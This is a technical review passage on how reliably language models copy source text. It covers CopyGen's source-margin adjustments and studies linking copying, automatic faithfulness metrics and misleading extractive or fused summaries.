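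Guo and colleagues instead encoded each token's distance from the start of the source or the copy as its remainders after division by 5, 7, 11 and 13. Trained on strings of up to 2,000 letters, their model copied random strings, repetitive strings and strings of identical letters at that length without error. A larger model with the position encoding that most current models use copied 97% of the random strings but only 26% of those with identical letters. The accuracy of Guo and colleagues' model on random strings collapsed just beyond 5,005 letters (5 × 7 × 11 × 13), where the combinations of remainders start to repeat. A model that predicts one token at a time can therefore copy reliably over a limited length if it can track its position in the source.

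### Long numbers, clauses and keys

Text that isn't repetitive can also be hard to copy. Haque, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Verbatim Data Transcription Failures in LLM Code Generation*, asked 11 models to write Python code containing lists of numbers such as 56745205.12641613782888039275. They counted a number as copied only if every digit appeared in the output in the right order. These numbers lack the grammar and meaning that help a model copy a sentence, so it can't use the surrounding digits to work out the right one.

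When the list had 100 numbers, 44% of the outputs in one round of tests and 39% in the other contained the whole list. When it had 300 or 500, none of the 4,400 outputs did. Model size did not reliably predict accuracy. A Llama model with 3 billion parameters copied 100 numbers perfectly in 95% of its runs, while a Mistral model with 123 billion never did.

The best model, gpt-oss-120b, copied lists of 100 numbers perfectly in every run, about 20,000 numbers in total. If it had been equally accurate on longer lists, it would have copied nearly all the lists of 300 perfectly. Instead, it copied none of them perfectly and included 74% of the numbers on average. Occasional independent slips cannot explain such a sudden drop. Haque and colleagues suspect that some models reached a limit on output length or ended a long repetitive text early. More than half of the outputs for 500 numbers looked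 like code and contained none of the numbers. We can learn little from these failures about how often a model gets a digit wrong while it is still copying. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores do not describe the best current ones.

Zhang and colleagues tested a wider range of material. In their benchmark, a model has to extract clauses from contracts into a structured format, quote evidence from scientific papers, explain a piece of code and reproduce it, or copy an artificial security key. An answer counts as correct only if it matches the expected text exactly, apart from differences in spacing, such as blank lines. The table gives the percentage of exact matches.

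| Task | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B after training on the task | GPT-4.1 nano | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts | 16 | 96 | 33 | 42 | 56 |
| Scientific papers | 77 | 94 | 80 | 80 | 77 |
| Code | 80 | 98 | 66 | 91 | 97 |
| Security keys | 67 | 90 | 81 | 78 | 99 |

DeepSeek V4 Pro copied almost every key but failed on nearly half of the contracts, even though contracts are much more like ordinary text than keys are. In the contract task, the model also has to find the right clauses, include their headings and numbering, and follow the required format. Training on 658 examples raised Qwen3-8B's score from 16% to 96%. Such a large gain from so few examples suggests that many of its failures came from misjudging what to include or how to format it, rather than from being unable to retype the words.

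### What the tests imply for ordinary prose

Wen and colleagues deliberately chose repetitive inputs, Guo and colleagues used runs of letters that hardly ever occur in real documents, and Haque and colleagues wanted text in which every digit matters and none is predictable. Their failure rates therefore don't show how often a model miscopies a news article. In ordinary prose, a few words are usually enough to identify a place in the source. Matching works well under that condition, as models' near-perfect copying of random letters shows. If a model copies 3,000 random letters without error nine times out of ten, it makes about one mistake in 28,000 letters.

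The scientific papers in Zhang and colleagues' benchmark are the closest of these tests to ordinary prose, and the larger models returned the exact passage from them about 80% of the time. For a 150-token passage, that would be an error rate of 0.15% per token if errors were independent, which is close to the 0.2% at which editing had a large advantage in the earlier calculation. The rate of wrong words is probably lower, because the 0.15% also includes cases where the passage ended in the wrong place.

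Some ordinary documents contain the kind of repetition that causes trouble. Two contract clauses may differ only in an amount, and the rows of a medication list may differ only in the drug and the dose. A wrong match could put a real figure from the source in the wrong clause or row. Prose carries another risk because a model can predict likely next words, which it can't do with random letters. It may therefore replace an unusual word with a common one, as in the change from "thwart" to "destabilize". Such a change can easily pass unnoticed, unlike a changed letter in a security key, which makes the key useless.

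An edit-based system avoids these errors in the words it keeps, but a model that retypes a whole document to change one paragraph risks making them in all the others.

### Wrong words and wrong endings

Zhang and colleagues describe two main types of error in their benchmark. In a substitution, the model writes a wrong token partway through the right passage. One model copying a key changed "IPv" to "Ipv" and then continued correctly. In an overrun, the model copies every token correctly but keeps copying past the end of the requested passage. A model can also stop too early. One that had to quote a laboratory procedure stopped after the first sentence and left out the sentence about the control cells.

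A model has to follow the source more closely to prevent substitutions, but leave it sooner to prevent overruns. Encouraging it to copy more would therefore reduce substitutions and increase overruns.

To see where the errors arise, Zhang and colleagues looked at the scores that a model gives to possible next tokens before it turns them into probabilities. They define the source margin as the score of the next source token minus the highest score of any other token:

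Δ = o[x] − max o[v], over all tokens v other than x

Here x is the next token in the source and o[v] is the model's score for a token v. A positive margin means that the source token has the highest score. Because a difference between scores corresponds to a ratio of probabilities, a margin of 6 makes the source token about 400 times as probable as its closest rival. At a margin of −0.2, the rival is about 1.2 times as probable as the source token, so a model that always picks the most probable token will choose the rival instead.

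Most correctly copied tokens have large positive margins. Substitutions typically occur where the margin is slightly below zero, and overruns typically occur where the passage has ended but the margin is still slightly above zero. A model's mistakes are therefore concentrated in a few close decisions.

### How CopyGen corrects the close decisions

Zhang and colleagues' system, CopyGen, adds three small networks to a language model without changing the model itself. These networks control when to copy, how far to copy and when to stop.

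To decide when to copy, a program finds the longest stretch at the end of the output that also occurs in the source. If this match is shorter than five tokens, the model generates its next token as usual, so a chance match on a common word doesn't start a copy. Otherwise, one of the small networks chooses between copying and generating based on the match's length and the model's internal state.

Another network proposes how far to copy, but its proposals are often too long. For the scientific papers, the median proposal was 197 tokens, and the median length CopyGen accepted was 140.

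To decide where to stop, the language model calculates the source margin of each proposed token. The last small network then adjusts each margin based on its value and the model's internal state at that point. CopyGen outputs the proposed tokens that come before the first one whose adjusted margin is zero or less. If it outputs none of them, the model generates a single token, with similar adjustments to the scores of possible source tokens.

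Suppose a user asks for the clinic sentence up to "March", and each word is one token. After the model writes "The clinic moved to Harbour", the match is five tokens long, and CopyGen proposes "Street in March after a pipe burst".

| Proposed token | Source margin | Adjustment | Adjusted margin | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Street | −0.2 | +1.5 | 1.3 | Accepted |
| in | 6.0 | 0 | 6.0 | Accepted |
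| March | 4.5 | 0 | 4.5 | Accepted |
| after | 0.4 | −1.1 | −0.7 | Rejected, so copying stops |

Without the adjustments, the model would have written another word, perhaps "Road", instead of "Street". Even if it had copied "Street", it would have gone on to write "after".

Averaged over three language models and the four tasks, CopyGen raised the share of exact matches from 51.9% to 70.3%. For language models already trained on the task, the average rose from 91.3% to 95.2%. On scientific papers, the share rose from 62% to 86%, but on contracts CopyGen reached only 24%, far below what training on the task achieved. CopyGen corrects copying errors but does much less to help a model choose what to copy or how to format it.

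The adjustment has to depend on context. Wrong words and true endings can have similar margins, and a fixed correction shifts both in the same direction. When Zhang and colleagues added 1 to each margin, Qwen3-8B's average on contracts, papers and code rose from 58% to 59%, while the learned adjustments raised it to 73%. CopyGen also needs suitable training examples. A version for Qwen3-8B trained only on papers and code did not improve results on contracts, though a version trained on contracts and code did almost as well on papers as one trained on papers.

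### Copying for speed

CopyGen also made the models about 15 times faster, because it can output many tokens at once. Other systems reuse source text only for speed. Zhang and colleagues tested two of them, LLMA and CopySpec, which propose a stretch of source text, have the language model check it all at once, and keep only the tokens the model would have written anyway. This is faster than generating tokens one at a time, but the output is the same, including any mistakes. If the source has "Street" but the model would have written "Road", the check rejects "Street" and the output is still "Road".

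LLMA increased the average speed from 59 to 282 tokens per second and CopySpec increased it to 192, but the share of exact matches stayed at 51.9% with both. A simple rule that ignored the model's predictions and always copied the longest matching continuation scored only 26%, with no exact matches on contracts or keys, because it could not reliably find the end of the requested passage.

Zhang and colleagues also ran CopyGen without its adjustments, so that it accepted source tokens only where the language model would have generated them anyway. Qwen3-8B was still 12 times faster than without CopyGen, but its exact matches fell from 77.0% to 60.5%, about the same as its 60.3% without CopyGen.

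## Are summaries that copy more also more faithful?

Human judges usually found summaries from 2020 and 2021 models more faithful when they contained more copied text. But a model's training data mattered too, and one model that reworded most of its source was more faithful than another that copied most of its text. Studies of newer models are fewer and much smaller.

### Sorting sentences by how much they copy

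Durmus, He and Diab (2020), in *FEQA*, sorted the sentences of machine-written summaries by how each could have been made from the source. Their categories run from the most copying to the least:

- Sentence extraction: the sentence is identical to one in the source.
- Span extraction: the sentence is an unbroken part of one source sentence.
- Word extraction: the sentence is what remains of one source sentence after some words are deleted. For example, "Capybara Joejoe has almost 60,000 followers" leaves out where the animal lives and which website the followers use.
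- Perfect fusion: the sentence joins pieces of two or more source sentences in their original order.

They also measured how many of a sentence's three-word sequences do not occur in the source.

The compared systems learned from either XSum (the BBC collection) or CNN/DailyMail (about 288,000 news articles with bullet-point summaries). They included the pointer-generator network of See and colleagues, as well as FastRL and BottomUp, which first select source sentences or words and then write from them. They also included BertSum, which builds on the pretrained network BERT, and TConv, which has no copying mechanism.

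The training dataset largely determined how much a system copied. After training on CNN/DailyMail, the pointer-generator network copied 70% of its sentences from the source, either whole or as an unbroken part of one source sentence. After training on XSum, none of the systems produced any sentences this way.

Durmus and colleagues then asked people to judge 200 sentences from each system. They left out whole-sentence and span extractions, which they considered very likely to be faithful.

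| Training data | System | New three-word sequences | Judged faithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/DailyMail | Pointer-generator | 13% | 70% |
| CNN/DailyMail | FastRL | 50% | 68% |
| CNN/DailyMail | BottomUp | 42% | 64% |
| CNN/DailyMail | BertSum | 39% | 95% |
| XSum | Pointer-generator | 97% | 40% |
| XSum | TConv | 99% | 39% |
| XSum | BertSum | 98% | 61% |

The two systems trained on both CNN/DailyMail and XSum were 30 and 34 points less faithful on XSum, where they copied far less. But among the CNN/DailyMail systems, those that copied more were not more faithful. BertSum wrote three times as many new word sequences as the pointer-generator network, yet judges rated 95% of BertSum's sentences faithful, compared with 70% of the pointer-generator's.

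Most XSum summaries contain details that the article lacks, which could also explain the gap between the collections. The errors fit this explanation, since systems trained on XSum more often added information, while those trained on CNN/DailyMail more often contradicted the source. One system trained on CNN/DailyMail wrote that the world's oldest person had died on March 5, 1898, which was her date of birth.

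Leaving out the extracted sentences also hides much of the benefit of copying. The pointer-generator network's 70% covers only the riskiest third of its output. If every extracted sentence were faithful, the overall rate would be about 91% for the pointer-generator and 96% for BertSum. Dreyer, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Tradeoff Between Abstractiveness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, later had people judge sentences of every kind from both systems, and found 92.5% of the pointer-generator's and 90% of BertSum's faithful. Although the pointer-generator was worse at writing, it was about as faithful as BertSum overall because it copied most of its output.

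### Making one model copy more or less

Systems that copy different amounts also differ in other ways, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of copying. Dreyer and colleagues therefore varied how much the same trained model copied. They used BART, a pretrained network for rewriting text, and trained it separately on CNN/DailyMail, XSum and Multi-News. In Multi-News, professional editors summarise groups of articles on the same story.

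Their method changes how the model chooses its words and requires no retraining. It multiplies the probability of a summary by a discount for each fragment f copied from the source:

λ(|f|) = 2^(−|f|²/h²)

Here |f| is the fragment's length in tokens, and h is the length at which the discount is one half. With h = 2, a two-token fragment halves the summary's score, a four-token fragment divides it by 16, and a ten-token fragment divides it by about 33 million. Ten tokens copied separately, however, divide it by less than 6. The model can therefore use the source's words if it breaks up the phrases they appear in. To encourage copying instead, Dreyer and colleagues divided by λ, so that long fragments raised the score.

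They measured abstractiveness on a scale from 0% for an exact copy to nearly 100% for a summary that shares no wording with the source. The score combines the shares of the summary's one-, two-, three- and four-word sequences that occur in the source with the longest common subsequence, which helps detect copied passages even when a synonym interrupts them.

One article in the paper reports that a zoo's panda cub made its debut on Wednesday in a five-minute live stream. The model's summaries with abstractiveness scores of 46% and 67% were correct. The summary with a score of 80% incorrectly stated that the cub was born on Wednesday in a live-streamed birth that lasted five minutes.

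The researchers collected judgements on 10,200 summaries, 600 from each of 17 combinations of model and setting. For each summary, three crowd workers who had passed a test judged one randomly chosen sentence against the nine most similar sentences in the source. The resulting rates correlated closely with those from professional annotators who read the full summaries and articles.

The table gives the share of summaries judged faithful, with their abstractiveness in brackets. The last column comes from a straight line that Dreyer and colleagues fitted to each model's results.

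| Training data | Most copying | No constraint | Least copying | Estimate at 50% abstractiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/DailyMail | 95% (10%) | 91% (18%) | 77% (71%) | 84% |
| Multi-News, 800 words | 82% (27%) | 74% (37%) | 54% (76%) | 69% |
| Multi-News, 500 words | 74% (34%) | 67% (46%) | 47% (80%) | 64% |
| XSum | 54% (56%) | 45% (81%) | 41% (88%) | 57% |

All four models became more faithful when the method favoured copying and less faithful when it discouraged copying. Steering a model away from its most probable words does not by itself explain the drop in faithfulness, because rewarding copying also does this. The experiment is therefore much better evidence for an effect of copying than a comparison between systems would be.

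The rate of decline depended on the training data. For every ten points of added abstractiveness, faithfulness fell by about three points for the CNN/DailyMail model, four for the XSum model and six for both Multi-News models. The starting levels differed even more. The CNN/DailyMail model was still more faithful at 71% abstractiveness than the 500-word Multi-News model was at 34% abstractiveness.

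Comparing the two Multi-News models suggests a cause. Both learned from the same human-written summaries, but one received 800 words of each group of articles and the other only 500. The summaries still covered the parts that were cut, so the 500-word model was trained more often to write things that were not in its input. It was less faithful across the whole range. XSum's summaries also train a model to do this, and rewarding copying does not undo that training. Even with the strongest reward in the experiment, the XSum model was faithful only 54% of the time.

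### Comparing systems at the same level of copying

If copying makes most summarisers more faithful, a new method can appear to improve faithfulness when it only increases copying. In *Faithful or Extractive?*, Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2021) designed a test for this.

They calculated the copy coverage of every human-written summary in the training data and divided the examples into four groups by coverage. They then trained a separate BART model on each group as a control model, without doing anything specifically to improve faithfulness. Three people judged each of 200 summaries from every model, and the model's score was the share of judgements that were "faithful".

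Plotting the four scores against the coverage of the models' summaries gives a curve that indicates how faithful a summariser can become just by learning to copy more. A system's effective faithfulness is its score minus the curve's value at the same coverage. A positive result means the system is more faithful than a control model with the same coverage.

Loss Truncation is a filter that drops the training examples hardest for a model to predict. Ladhak and colleagues tested it on Gigaword, where a model writes a headline from the first sentence of a news article. Headlines from the model trained with the filter had a coverage of 79.55% and a faithfulness score of 87.17%. An ordinary BART model trained on all the data scored 83.33% on faithfulness, so the filter seems to raise faithfulness by almost four points.

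The two nearest control models had coverages of 73.64% and 86.94%, with scores of 86.67% and 89.17%. A straight line between them gives the control score at Loss Truncation's coverage:

86.67 + (79.55 − 73.64)/(86.94 − 73.64) × (89.17 − 86.67) ≈ 87.78

Loss Truncation's effective faithfulness is therefore 87.17 − 87.78, or about −0.6. A control model that copied as much would have scored slightly higher.

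The same calculation works for the other systems. One, by Goyal and Durrett, trains only on the summary words that DAE, an automatic checker, accepts as supported. Another, a selector built by Ladhak and colleagues, takes one summary from each control model, rejects those that a checker trained on human judgements rates as unfaithful, and keeps the remaining summary that copies least. The last column gives results for WikiHow, a collection of how-to instructions with one-sentence summaries.

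| System | Coverage, Gigaword | Judged faithful, Gigaword | Control at the same coverage | Effective faithfulness, Gigaword | Effective faithfulness, WikiHow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART, all data | 76.1% | 83.3% | 87.1% | −3.8 | −1.2 |
| Loss Truncation | 79.6% | 87.2% | 87.8% | −0.6 | −0.9 |
| DAE training | 78.2% | 86.3% | 87.5% | −1.2 | +0.3 |
| Selector | 64.6% | 84.2% | 81.7% | +2.5 | +1.2 |

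(One table in the paper seems to have its coverage and faithfulness columns swapped for WikiHow. The last column corrects for this, and the corrected values match the paper's account of which systems lie above the curve.)

Of the two previously published methods, Loss Truncation failed on both datasets and DAE training passed only on WikiHow. The selector passed on both. But most of these differences are smaller than two points, and with 200 summaries per system, chance alone can easily move a score by that much.

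Ladhak and colleagues conclude that the published methods improved faithfulness mainly by copying more, but their Gigaword figures support a weaker conclusion. The curve rises by only 0.6 points between the coverage of ordinary BART and that of Loss Truncation, while the filter gained 3.8 points, so extra copying can account for only a small part of the gain. The test does show that the filter had no clear advantage over the simpler method of training on examples that all copy to a similar degree.

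The researchers also replaced the selector's checker with the human judgements. For each Gigaword article, they chose the least copied summary that people had judged faithful. These summaries scored 98% for faithfulness with a coverage of only 64%. This is an upper limit, because the same judgements were used to choose the summaries and to score them. Still, at least one of the four models nearly always wrote a faithful headline, often with a good deal of new wording, so the harder problem was identifying that headline.

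### Automatic scores that favour copied text

Human judgements are expensive, so many researchers use programs that score how well a source supports a summary. If these programs give higher scores to summaries that reuse the source's wording, their results will overstate how much copying improves faithfulness.

Durmus, Ladhak and Hashimoto (2022), in *Spurious Correlations in Reference-Free Evaluation of Text Generation*, compared human ratings of 16 summarisation systems with scores from DAE and FactCC, two models trained to detect unsupported content. Both models' scores correlated more strongly with copy density, which reflects the length of the copied fragments, than with the human ratings. For FactCC, the correlation was 0.59 with copy density and 0.36 with the human ratings. For DAE, the figures were 0.76 and 0.38.

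Density alone ranked the systems as well as either model did. It picked the system that people had rated more faithful in 81% of pairs, compared with 80% for DAE and 79% for FactCC. But among faithful systems that did not copy very long passages, all three were right only about 40% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Durmus and colleagues then trained a new checker to rely less on density, and it was right for 59% of these pairs.

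The 2020 study of copying categories had already found a similar weakness in simpler scores based on word overlap with the source. These correlated weakly with human judgements on CNN/DailyMail and not at all on XSum, where the systems copied little. Durmus and colleagues proposed a different kind of score, FEQA, which turns a summary into questions, has a model answer them from the source, and checks whether the answers match. Its correlation with human judgements was 0.32 on CNN/DailyMail and 0.26 on XSum, so it depended less on copying but was still far from reliable.

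Several newer scores are also easy to inflate. In *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, Ramprasad and Wallace (2024) appended random sentences from the source to summaries with known errors. Four of the six scores they tested rose sharply, often by as much as when a person had corrected the error. Adding an empty statement could also raise a score. For a sentence about the release of the PlayStation 4, AlignScore, one of the four, rose from 0.33 to 0.76 when a second sentence asserted that the summary matched the document.

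Using a language model, GPT-4o mini, to rate the summaries was more robust, but it sometimes rated factuality instead of faithfulness. When the researchers altered a source so that it contradicted well-known facts, the model rated a true but unsupported summary above a supported one in 3.1% of cases, compared with 0.2% for unaltered sources.

Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025), in *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, ran similar tests on human-written summaries of science-fiction stories, human-rights judgments and computer science papers. They tested six scores on each collection, and inserting an unrelated sentence from the source raised the average score in 16 of the 18 combinations. This is partly because each score is an average over sentences, so adding one well-supported sentence raises it even when the other sentences' scores stay the same.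 A system that pads its summaries with copied sentences still gets the higher score.

Their paraphrasing test checks more directly for a bias against new wording. When GPT-4o reworded the legal summaries, the average AlignScore fell from 0.52 to 0.38, and another score, SummaC-Conv, fell from 0.33 to 0.21. An automatic check found contradictions in only 0.4% of the reworded sentences, though no person verified the rewording. Two other scores, MiniCheck and UniEval, rose slightly on the same texts. On the stories and the scientific papers, paraphrasing changed no average by more than 0.04. The size of the bias therefore depends on the score and the kind of text.

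### Evidence from newer language models

There is little evidence on large language models. The studies from 2025 and 2026 test models released in 2025 or earlier, and none of them repeats Ladhak and colleagues' comparison of systems at equal levels of copying. In question answering, Long and colleagues found that models whose answers copied more also hallucinated less, but this is a correlation between models that differ in other ways.

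*BLooP* (Iyer and Caragea, 2026) is the closest recent counterpart to the experiment by Dreyer and colleagues. Its program finds the tokens that follow the latest output token anywhere in the source, and adds a fixed amount to their scores before the model picks the next token. After "Harbour", for example, it would favour "Street". For Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, the amount was 3, which makes a favoured token about 20 times as probable relative to the others. This changed the model's top choice at about 10% of steps on CNN/DailyMail.

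Judges compared 50 pairs of Llama's summaries, one written with the program and one without. They found the version with more copying more faithful in 9 pairs, less faithful in 4 and equally faithful in 37. They saw no difference in readability and were almost evenly split on which version was more informative. The direction of the faithfulness result agrees with the older studies, but if the program had no effect, a split at least as uneven as 9 to 4 would occur by chance about a quarter of the time.

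Asking a model to extract important sentences before writing the summary also encourages copying. Yuan and Zhang (2025), in *Understanding LLM Reasoning for Abstractive Summarization*, compared this and seven other prompting strategies for GPT-4.1 with a plain request for a summary on eight datasets. The plain request scored above average on AlignScore, an automatic measure of faithfulness. For work that demands strict faithfulness, they recommend GPT-5 rather than any of the eight strategies, because it had the highest automatic faithfulness scores with only the plain request.

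Extracting first only weakly restricts the summary in this design. GPT-4.1 retypes the selected sentences and then writes the summary from scratch with the whole document still in its input, so it can ignore the extracts, reword them or add to them. The comparison measured faithfulness with AlignScore and a version of SummaC, which may also have given higher scores to summaries with more of the source's wording.

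*GenerationPrograms* (Wan, Hirsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that ties the writing more closely to the selected sentences. GPT-4o first writes a short program that specifies which source sentences to use and whether to paraphrase, shorten or merge them. A separate call to the model then carries out each operation using only the sentences specified for it, and the system cites those sentences automatically.

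Wan and colleagues tested summaries that each covered several news articles, scoring how well the cited sentences supported the text. Their system scored 90 out of 100, compared with 55 when GPT-4o wrote the summary and its citations together. The two sets of summaries were about equally similar to human-written ones, scoring 19.3 and 20.0. However, 32% of the sentences in the lower-scoring summaries had no citation, which reduced the support score even when the source backed those sentences, so the 35-point gap overstates the difference in faithfulness.

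## How can a summary made only of copied text still mislead?

Summaries that copy more are usually more faithful. But a copied sentence can still mislead, because its meaning depends partly on the sentences around it, and a summary leaves most of those out.

### Five problems with copied sentences

*Extractive is not Faithful* (Zhang, Wan and Bansal, 2022) sorts these problems into five types. Several of its examples come from a CNN article about Mount Everest. According to the article, most climbers fail to reach the top but leave thousands of pounds of rubbish behind, so an Indian army team plans to go up and collect some of it. The article also mentions that more than 200 climbers have died trying to reach the summit.

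- Incorrect coreference: a word such as "that" or "she" refers to one thing in the source and another in the summary. Shortened, one summary reads: "Most climbers don't succeed. That's why an army group plans to pick up waste." In the article, "that" refers to the rubbish. In the summary, it refers to the climbers' failure.
- Incomplete coreference: the word has nothing clear to refer to. Suppose a source discusses a director and a surgeon, both women, and the summary is "She resigned in May. The board has not replaced her." Readers cannot tell which of them resigned.
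- Incorrect discourse: a linking word or part of a sentence attaches to the wrong neighbour. One system, which copies parts of sentences, put "More than 200 climbers have died" just before "to clean up the trash", as if the cleaning had killed them.
- Incomplete discourse: a linking word has lost the text it links to. One summary starts "But they do leave their trash. Thousands of pounds of it." It never gives the other half of the contrast.
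- Other misleading information: the sentences are clear by themselves, but the selection gives a wrong impression. Suppose a source reads "Two patients died during the trial. The drug caused neither death." A summary that copies only the first sentence invites readers to blame the drug.

The researchers ran 16 extractive systems on 100 CNN/DailyMail articles to find out how common these problems are. Two people independently checked each of the 1,600 summaries, then discussed most of their disagreements. Misleading selection is more subjective, so it counted only if both people saw it. They found at least one problem in 484 summaries, or 30.3%.

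The researchers also tested whether five existing automatic scores could detect the problems, and built a new score, ExtEval. The table shows correlations with the human labels, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relationship.

| Problem | Share of summaries | Best existing score | ExtEval's check for this problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect coreference | 3.9% | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| Incomplete coreference | 15.4% | 0.21 | 0.48 |
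| Incorrect discourse | 1.1% | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| Incomplete discourse | 10.7% | 0.29 | 0.61 |
| Other misleading information | 4.9% | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| All types combined | 30.3% | 0.37 | 0.54 |

FactCC and DAE, the two trained checkers that favoured copied text in earlier tests, had overall correlations of only 0.11 and 0.05. They check each sentence, or each grammatical link within it, against the source, so a copied sentence tends to pass regardless of the sentences around it. ExtEval compares what a pronoun refers to in the source and in the summary, and looks for linking words whose neighbouring sentence is missing. It performed best overall, as expected of a score designed for these five problems, but it hardly detected misleading selection.

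The system with the fewest problems copied the first three sentences of each article, which usually belong together. The most problems came from two systems that chose the source text overlapping most with the human-written summary. They often took sentences from the middle of an article, where pronouns and linking words depend on earlier text. Choosing more relevant sentences can therefore make these problems more common.

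### When a few deleted words change the claim

Deleting words within a sentence can be more misleading, because it can remove the words that a claim depends on. Malmi and colleagues give an example from LaserTagger, their tagging system. According to the source sentence, the postal service "was in no way responsible" for a plane crash in Florida in 1996. LaserTagger deleted "in no way", leaving the claim that the postal service was responsible.

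All 15 words of that output come from the source, in their original order. Its copy coverage is 1.00 and its copy density is 6.33, compared with 0.90 and 4.50 for the edited clinic sentence, but neither measure detects that the claim has been reversed. Malmi and colleagues picked the example by hand, so it doesn't show how often such reversals happen.

Deletion can also strengthen a claim without reversing it. Puzikov (2021), in *Evaluation Discrepancy Discovery*, trained a model to shorten news sentences only by deleting words, then examined the 200 outputs that least matched the expected ones. One source sentence said that Aleksandar Vucic "voiced hope" that Germany would give Serbia stronger support. The output was "Aleksandar spoke Germany will give stronger support to Serbia." This is ungrammatical and, more seriously, turns a hope into a prediction.

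The expected outputs were often poor too. A program had built them from news headlines, and Puzikov found only 63 of the 200 both grammatical and informative. A model that learns from such data will learn some bad deletions.

A medical conclusion shows how much can depend on conditions that look like minor details. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, quote a trial of dulaglutide, a diabetes drug, in young people. The trial's conclusion specifies a weekly dose of 0.75 or 1.5 mg and a period of 26 weeks, and adds that the drug had no effect on body mass index. A program could delete all of that and leave:

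"Dulaglutide was superior to placebo in improving glycaemic control among youths with type 2 diabetes."

A summary can mislead by leaving out that a result applies only to two doses and half a year. Every remaining word is accurate, but readers may assume that the benefit is general and lasting.

LLaMA 3.3 70B, which wrote its summary from scratch, went further and called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option". The trial's conclusion does not mention safety, and it is written in the past tense, which limits the claim to the patients in the trial. *Generics in science communication*, a 2026 study of how people read scientific conclusions, found that participants took general present-tense claims to apply more widely than claims in the past tense or with a hedge such as "might".

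Peters and Chin-Yee counted how often summaries broadened a conclusion by switching to the present tense, dropping a quantity or turning a finding into a recommendation. When six models from 2024 and 2025 were simply asked to summarize 100 medical abstracts, the rate ranged from 14% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 71% for LLaMA 3.3 70B. Copying would prevent many of these changes, because a system that can only keep or delete words cannot turn "was associated" into "is associated". But it could still broaden a conclusion by deleting the dose or the time limit.

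Systems that copy whole sentences can also lose a condition if they leave out the sentence that states it. *Concise Answers to Complex Questions* (2023), a study of summaries of long answers, mentions one answer with the disclaimer "I'm talking about poverty in U.S." Without the disclaimer, readers could take the rest of the answer as a claim about poverty everywhere.

### Joining two supported sentences

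Sentence fusion adds another risk, because the way a system joins two sentences can make a claim that is in neither of them. Take an invented source: "Dr Patel replaced Dr Reed in June. Dr Reed had misread a scan." Two possible fusions are:

- "Dr Patel replaced Dr Reed in June because Dr Reed had misread a scan."
- "Dr Patel, who had misread a scan, replaced Dr Reed in June."

Adding "because" gives a reason for the replacement that the source does not give, and adding "who" puts the blame on the wrong doctor. Both are very common words, so a restricted insertion vocabulary would be unlikely to prevent either error.

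Lebanoff, Muchovej and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Sentence Fusion in Abstractive Summarization*, asked crowd workers to judge summary sentences that each fused two sentences from an article. The workers rated 61.7% of the 500 sentences from five summarisers of the time as faithful to the article, compared with 88.4% of the 100 from human-written summaries. They also classified how each sentence combined its two sources. "Concatenation" joins an unbroken piece of one source sentence to an unbroken piece of the other, and "replacement" replaces a name, pronoun or description in one sentence with one from the other.

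| Method of fusion | Judged faithful | Content found in the two highlighted source sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Concatenation, pieces of similar length | 83% | 94% |
| Concatenation, one piece longer | 69% | 85% |
| Replacement | 53% | 78% |
| Other | 25% | 27% |

Larger unbroken pieces seem safer, but even the simplest kind of joining failed about one time in six. The 25% for other methods is probably too low. A program had highlighted two source sentences as the best match, but for this group they were usually the wrong ones, which may have misled the judges. Judges may also favour copied wording, since people sometimes see a fusion as less truthful when it reuses less of the source, according to *Learning to Fuse Sentences with Transformers for Summarization* (2020).

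Faithfulness also depends on how a system chooses what to join. The pointer-generator network mostly concatenated, and 77% of its fused sentences were faithful, though it rarely fused sentences and the figure rests on only 37 of them. For BottomUp, a closely related system that first selects the words to copy, the figure was 57%. Lebanoff and colleagues suspect that BottomUp joins pieces that do not belong together.

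Newer studies find that fusion is still common and still causes errors. *Fine-Grained Natural Language Inference Based Faithfulness Evaluation for Diverse Summarisation Tasks* (2024) reports that between 18% and 48% of summary sentences in the datasets it examined combined more than one source sentence. At least half of these drew on source sentences that did not fit within a span of five consecutive sentences. Fusing sentences that are further apart leaves out more of the context between them.

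*KSOD* (2025) looked at failed fusions by open language models, including Llama 3.1 8B, and found difficulty with conjunctions in all of them. This suggests that the linking word is the weak point, but a sample made up only of failures doesn't measure how often fusion fails.

In *Generating Faithful and Complete Hospital-Course Summaries from the Electronic Health Record* (2024), some incorrect statements in the generated summaries consisted entirely of copied text. Annotators marked 11% of the elements they checked as incorrect and considered most of those errors critical. Many of the errors came from wrongly combining two concepts in a patient's notes, such as an antibiotic and the reason for prescribing it.

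### Is it hallucination if no word is invented?

If a hallucination is content that the source does not support, the sentence about the postal service contains one, because the source contradicts it. Someone who checks a summary only for invented names and numbers would miss it. The same applies to the example of the doctor who misread a scan.

An unclear "she" is harder to classify. The source supports the sentence as it was originally meant, but a reader may think "she" refers to someone else. This is not an error if the definition covers only unsupported claims, but it can count as one if the definition also includes supported text that is likely to confuse or mislead.

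The choice has a large effect on the results of Zhang, Wan and Bansal. They treat incorrect coreference and incorrect discourse as unsupported, and the other three types as supported but potentially misleading. Of the same 1,600 summaries:

- none contains an invented word;
- at most 5.1% contain an unsupported claim;
- 30.3% have a problem under the broad definition.

The apparent benefit of copying also depends on which errors are counted. The researchers cite two earlier estimates for abstractive summaries of the same news collection. One found unsupported claims in about 30% of summaries. The other, which also counted errors in coreference, discourse and grammar, found problems in about 42%. Copying appears to reduce errors from 30% to 5% under the narrow definition, but only from 42% to 30% under the broad one. These comparisons are rough because the studies tested different systems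 and counted somewhat different errors.

Evaluation methods differ in the same way. *Averaging Bias* (2026) includes a prompt for a model to judge a single summary sentence against the source. The copied sentence about the army team would probably pass, because the model would not see the summary sentence before it. By contrast, the instructions in *FineSurE* (2024) list as errors both pronouns with wrong or missing antecedents and false links of time or cause between statements.

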